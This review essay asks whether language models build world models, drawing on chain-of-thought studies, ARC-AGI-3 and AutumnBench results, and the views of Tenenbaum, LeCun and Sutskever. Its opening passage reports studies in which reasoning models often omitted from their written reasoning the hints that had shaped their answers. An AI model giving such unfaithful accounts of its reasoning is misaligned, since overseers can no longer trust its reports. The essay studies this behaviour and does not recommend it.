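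Researchers often test for such shortcuts by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the network switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. But a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. These rates vary with the task and the model, so neither is a general measure of honesty, but in both studies the written reasoning often left out a hint that had affected the answer.

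*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. For example, a hint might lead a network to consider option B, and the network might then choose B because of the arguments it writes down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that networks often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which is harder to explain in this way.

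Changing the text is a better test. He and colleagues let four open models finish their reasoning on mathematics problems, then replaced it with filler and made them answer at once. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on one set of problems, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on a harder one. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning instead made almost no difference. But finished reasoning usually contains the answer, so the network may only have had to find and copy it. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the text, but not how much each earlier step contributed.

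Intervening on the activations can help here too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, 2026) looked for internal concepts that a network uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly. They then removed these concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The size of this drop varied a lot between layers, and similarity between the written reasoning and the network's internal concepts did not reliably predict it.

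A network is more likely to rely on its written reasoning when it can't reach the answer without it. It can often answer a multiple-choice question in one pass, so it may not use the reasoning it writes. It can't track a long enough list of cup swaps in one pass, so the text has to carry the intermediate results. Even then, as He and colleagues note, the text needn't be in a form that people can understand.

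### Whose model is it?

When a network writes a table of cups and then reads it, we could say that the model belongs to the network. The network determined what was written, and the letters "B C A D E" stand for cups only because something reads them that way. On this view, the text is like a person's notes, which mean little without the person.

But the same network may be unable to do the task without its notes. The hangman hosts had the same weights whether or not they could reread their notes, but they usually kept a consistent secret only when they could. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* credits Levy and colleagues with the view that written reasoning is best considered an "externalized computational state". The case for locating the model in the text is even stronger when the text is a program, since anyone can run it without the network that wrote it. In the study by Wong and colleagues,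 the interpreter also made the answers consistent with each other, which Llama might not have done by itself.

We could avoid choosing by attributing the model to the whole system of network, text and interpreter. This fits the way such systems work, but it lets a system count as containing a model very easily. A chatbot connected to a chess program would then contain an excellent model of chess, even if the network had learned nothing about the game. However, a system that works out a game's rules and writes a program for them has built a model, while one that calls a finished chess program has only used one.

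The answer depends on whether the claim is about the network alone or the whole system, including its notes and tools. In Rodionov's experiments, the language model built the simulator as a program file, and the system as a whole contained and used it. This doesn't show that the network had a similar model in its activations. A researcher who wants to know what training put into the weights should test the network without its notes or tools, while someone deciding whether to rely on a product should test it with them. The two tests can give different results, each correct for what was tested. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra failed all five of Lee's longest lists by itself but solved all five with a program to keep track of the rooms.

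## What modelling abilities would general intelligence need beyond learned representations?

A system could contain good models of Othello and Manhattan and still be unable to cope with a situation that neither covers. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argue that people cope with new situations because they learn by building models. They contrast this with pattern recognition, learning which output goes with which input for a particular task. Someone who has built a model of something knows how it works and can use that knowledge to explain, imagine and plan.

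Lake and colleagues use the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN, a network trained by reinforcement learning, played for about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had played for two, although later versions came much closer. Lake and colleagues also list other goals a player could adopt, such as getting the lowest possible score or dying as quickly as possible. Someone who understands Frostbite can switch to these goals at once, but a network that has learned only which moves earn the most points needs more training.

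The contrast isn't absolute, since a network that starts by learning patterns may end up with a model inside it, as the Othello network did. But the contrast suggests six abilities that researchers can test without first agreeing on what counts as a model.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Learning a new system from few observations | Work out an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person |
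| Answering what-if questions | Predict the result of an action nobody has tried |
| Combining known parts into a new model | Handle familiar mechanisms in a combination nobody has met before |
| Revising a model after a surprise | Notice that a rule has changed and stop relying on it |
| Choosing informative experiments | Pick the action that best separates the remaining explanations |
| Keeping what was learned | Learn the tenth game faster because of the first nine |

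In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "world model induction" to mean inferring and revising a model through interaction. They distinguish a model of one particular thing, such as a map of New York, from general knowledge, such as how solid objects move. General knowledge makes most candidate models improbable before the learner has seen anything, so by Bayes' rule a few observations can be enough to settle on one. They propose testing world model induction with games that have new rules, are easy for people to pick up, and differ enough to require different kinds of model. Since no game stays new for long, they also want a process that keeps generating new ones.

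A high score on such games wouldn't prove that a system builds models. Ying and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether a system with no model could also adapt quickly, by generalising from patterns in a huge and varied training set. They therefore want researchers to study how a system explores and to probe its internal representations, as well as measuring its score.

### Learning a game from scratch

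The best-known games of this kind are in the ARC-AGI-3 test (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, as in Rodionov's experiments with these games. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

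The score compares how many actions an agent takes with how many first-time human players take. An agent gets full credit for finishing a level in as many actions as those players, up to 115% for using fewer, and partial credit for using more. Extra credit on some levels can therefore make up for partial credit on others, but an agent must finish every level to score 100% on a game.

When the games came out in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best official score, 7.78%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest results, from December 4. The table shows scores from the foundation's standard set-up and from one with an adapter that preserves a model's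 reasoning between moves.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. These results are strong evidence that AI systems can learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person. But the score counts only moves, and a model can reason for any length of time between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run, which scored 99.9%, cost about $19,000.

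It's also hard to tell how unfamiliar the games were. On an earlier ARC test, Gemini 3 matched numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, though the prompt never said which colour each number stood for. This suggests that it had seen similar puzzles in training. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that private tests must differ clearly from anything public. Companies may have trained their newer models on many similar games, though most human players have also played video games before.

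Part of the early human lead may have come from better visual perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitates the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text. It did not reproduce the advantage in number of steps that people had on the original games. The sample is small, and some of the puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly, but the result is a reason not to treat every failure on a visual game as a failure to build a model.

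ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Other teams make the model write its rules as a program. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model decide which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes and checks a program that imitates the game, as Rodionov's agents did, and uses it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 98.98% on the public games this way. However, the team ran Opus first, reran any game that scored below 80 with Fable, and kept the better result, so some games had two attempts.

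A system can complete games without writing a program. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.0 pictures of the screen, a way to look up earlier pictures, and two files for notes in ordinary language. It completed all 25 public games in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for first-time human players. Its notes may well describe the same rules that another system would write as code. The result is evidence about the whole system, including its notes and tools, rather than about the network's activations.

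### Keeping what was learned

The large differences between set-ups come mostly from memory. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter probably allows a fairer comparison with them.

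Han and colleagues measured what each kind of help adds by giving GPT-5.6 Sol one improvement after another.

| What the set-up adds to the one above | Score |
|---|---|
| Official set-up, with the screen as text | 13.33 |
| Pictures of the screen | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes | 70.05 |
| Every earlier picture, available on request | 94.10 |
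| Exact colour values | 99.00 |

The notes added only about 4 points, while access to the earlier pictures added 24. This makes sense, because notes contain only what seemed important at the time. A player who later suspects that a small blue square controls a door may need to check whether the square was there ten moves ago. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the parts were added, though. When the researchers put the text version of the screen back into the finished system, the score hardly changed, so pictures don't always add 34 points.

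*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs on one graphics card without internet access. The system tests its ideas with short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% without training any weights on the test games.

So these systems can keep what they learn for as long as a game lasts, but it's less clear that they keep anything useful for the next game. Someone who has played several platform games usually learns another quickly, and Ying and colleagues treat this as a separate ability. ARC-AGI-3 scores each game by itself, so it doesn't show whether a system improves from game to game. A system could carry its files over, but the file of rules for one game might be useless in another, and the network that reads it has the same weights as before. The evidence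 for this ability is the weakest of the six.

### Other questions about the same world

A player could learn enough to win a game without being able to answer many other questions about it, because winning tests the player's model only in the situations that come up along the way. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a test that avoids this problem. Players explore each of its 43 small grid worlds for as long as they like, without a goal or a score. In one world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink.

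The player then faces one of three tasks. In a prediction task, they see a series of frames with parts hidden and choose which of six pictures completes the last one. In a planning task, they have to make part of the grid match a given arrangement. In the third task, one of the rules changes partway through, and the player has to say when. Players know beforehand which kind of task to expect, but not the details, so it helps to learn how the whole world works.

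The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on all three kinds of task. However, the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had only one attempt. On a task marked right or wrong, people therefore get full marks if about five of the 20 succeed. If everyone guessed in the prediction task, five or more would be right about 23% of the time, whereas a single guess is right 17% of the time. The comparison therefore shows how well a good player does and exaggerates a typical player's lead over the models.

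The models also had trouble revising their beliefs. In the prediction task, they sometimes recognised that the frames contradicted the rules they had learned, but used those rules anyway. How much a surprise should change a player's mind depends on how often flukes happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rule has changed, and that under the old rule the balloon would still rise by chance 1% of the time. If a new rule would always make it rise, then

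odds of a change after one surprise = (0.01 × 1) : (0.99 × 0.01), or about 1 : 1

After two surprises the odds are about 100 to 1. In a world without chance events, one surprise is enough. A good player therefore has to learn how regular a world is before knowing how seriously to take a surprise. People did about equally well in worlds with and without chance events, but the models did worse in worlds without them.

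All five models are old. Many levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games introduce something that doesn't fit what the player has learned so far, so the latest scores suggest that current systems are much better at revising their models. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a player can predict what would have happened after a different move, or pursue a new goal in a world they already know. A system that has written an accurate program for a game could do both by running it, but a system that has only learned how to win might not be able to.

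### Choosing experiments

To learn quickly, a player also has to choose what to try. Suppose eight rules fit everything the player has seen so far. An action that would have one result under four of them and another under the rest eliminates half the list, and three actions that each halve the remaining list leave a single rule. Testing the rules one at a time could take seven actions.

People exploring AutumnBench's worlds experimented by resetting the world, or waiting to see what it did by itself, more than models did. Each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried, while the two together made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated most of what they had just done. The overlap between their actions before and after averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for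 the models. Repeating a series of actions with one change is a controlled experiment, and Warrier and colleagues think people were doing this, although they haven't shown that it caused people's better scores.

The newer results on ARC-AGI-3 are more favourable to AI. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had programs play at random for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could finish any level after the first by luck. A player therefore has to find out how each game works. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all the levels, so it is unlikely to have wasted many of them on uninformative experiments.

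But the score counts every action alike, whether the player is testing an idea or carrying out a plan. A system that chose its experiments badly could make up for it by finding shorter routes to the goal once it knew the rules. Running current models on AutumnBench would give clearer evidence, because it separates exploration from the task that follows.

### Proving new theorems

The most impressive evidence that language models can combine known ideas comes from mathematics. Faisal mentions two proofs from 2026. One is OpenAI's, for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid flows under an outside force. The other is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines.

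A cycle is a route along the lines of a graph that returns to its starting point without visiting any other point twice. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut off one part of the graph from another. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each line exactly twice. In a triangular pyramid, the outlines of the four faces form such a list, because each of the six edges borders two faces. Most graphs aren't the frame of a solid, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Checking examples can't prove the conjecture either, because there are infinitely many graphs.

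Sol had no finished proof to copy, so it had to go beyond what people had already worked out. Results like this show that language models can do more than rearrange solutions people have already written down.

It's less clear what they show about modelling. A list of cycles doesn't have to represent anything outside mathematics, so showing that one exists isn't the same as constructing a model of something. The problem also came with complete rules, so Sol didn't have to discover what a graph is by observation, or revise the definition when observations contradicted it. Sol scored only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official set-up, which puzzled OpenAI. So a model can solve a hard problem whose rules it knows and still do badly at simple games whose rules it has to discover, at least when it can't keep its earlier reasoning.

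Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks this year's proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning, memory and exploration. The team says AI has shown that it can work exhaustively through open problems once they are formalised. Outside mathematics, most of the model building often happens during formalisation, because somebody has to decide what the objects are and which of their properties matter. The ARC Prize Foundation plans its next test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027 and intends it to cover tasks that require new ideas.

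### What would change each side's mind?

Tenenbaum (2026) develops the 2017 argument further in *Language Is Not All You Need*, arguing that intelligence starts with modelling the world and that language comes later. Mice have no language and no training corpus, yet they quickly learn to handle objects. His favourite example from people is how they judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. A program that simulates the next few moments of a scene predicts these judgments without any training on that task. It can also predict whether bumping the table will knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones.

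Tenenbaum would therefore use language models to translate between words and such programs, as in the model synthesis system that built a new program for each question about sport. He doubts that training ever larger networks on text is the best route to human-like intelligence, although he calls it "a bet worth pursuing". He also admits that his own approach has a serious gap, because cognitive scientists have had to write at least part of the code for these models, and nobody does that for a child.

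His evidence against language models is their uneven abilities. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Such examples go out of date quickly, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores count against his view that these models generalise only weakly beyond their training data. The scores don't refute his main claim, because the models needed far more text than any child hears. He would have to give up that claim if a network trained only to predict, on about as much experience as a child has, learned new games and physical tasks as fast as children do and gave consistent answers without a separate simulator. His claim about minds would fail if infants and mice couldn't predict the results of their actions in new situations.

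In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes a separate network that learns to predict the next state of the world from the present state and an action. To plan, the system would consider several sequences of actions, use this network to predict where each would lead, and choose the one whose predicted outcome best meets its objectives. The network would predict an abstract summary of the next state and leave out unpredictable details, such as how every leaf on a tree will move.

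LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail on long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error that the model can't recover from, then an output of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* repeats this argument. The formula is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed five lists of 1,000 room swaps, writing about 28,000 tokens for each, and got all five right. If it had made an average of one permanent error per 10,000 tokens, it would have had about a 6% chance of getting each list right and less than a one in a million chance of getting all five right. Either errors are now extremely rare or the model corrects most of them.

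*Why We Need World Models for AGI* also reports an experiment with a game called FLUX. Agents that could see the game's exact state won about 79% of the time, while language models that read about the game in text won 11%. This fits LeCun's view, but the agents had also practised in a simulator the researchers had prepared from the rules, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from seeing the exact state.

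The ARC-AGI-3 systems that write programs support LeCun in one respect, because they plan with an explicit model of how actions change the world. But a language model wrote the explicit model, and Han and colleagues got equally good results without a program. LeCun is most concerned with the physical world, where movement is continuous and things keep changing while a system decides what to do. Neither these games nor theorem proving tests those conditions. The best evidence against him would be a language model that controls a robot in unfamiliar kitchens as well as systems of his design do, after the same amount of experience.

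Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued almost the opposite in a public conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in March 2023. He said that text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text well enough has to learn something about the world that produced it. He gave the example of predicting the criminal's name on the last page of a detective novel, which requires understanding the plot.

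The Othello network supports this view, since it learned the board from lists of moves. Two other networks count against a strong version of it: one predicted orbits almost perfectly without a usable law of force, and one that read Manhattan taxi routes had only a patchy map. Sutskever could reply that those networks saw too narrow a range of data, and the results from random walks and random games give that reply some support. To be testable, his claim has to predict that networks with a lower loss on varied text also have more accurate and coherent internal models. If the loss kept falling and tests of coherence stopped improving, he would have to accept that networks can get better at prediction without building more coherent models. However, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people.

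Some researchers think machines don't entirely lack any ability that people have, and that the remaining gap is one of efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition of general intelligence fits this view: a system must be able to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person. But the foundation is less committed to the view, since *ARC-AGI-3* describes language models that answer without reasoning as limited to retrieving and blending patterns from their training data, which sounds like a difference in kind.

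An ability that doesn't improve however much data, computing or memory a system gets would be evidence against the efficiency view. Warrier and colleagues offer something like this. When they ranked their five models by cost, scores rose steadily with cost in 25 of the 43 worlds, and they conclude that more computing won't remove the limits they see in the other 18. But one model out of order is enough to break a steady rise, and with one run per problem this could easily happen by chance. The leading models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, which made it look like a better candidate, but models beat it within months.

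Those who believe in a difference in kind likewise have to name in advance a task that no amount of scaling will solve. Both sides also have to say which resource they are using to measure efficiency. The best systems already need fewer actions than people on ARC-AGI-3, but a ten-year-old is still thousands of times more efficient if we count the words each has encountered before the first move.
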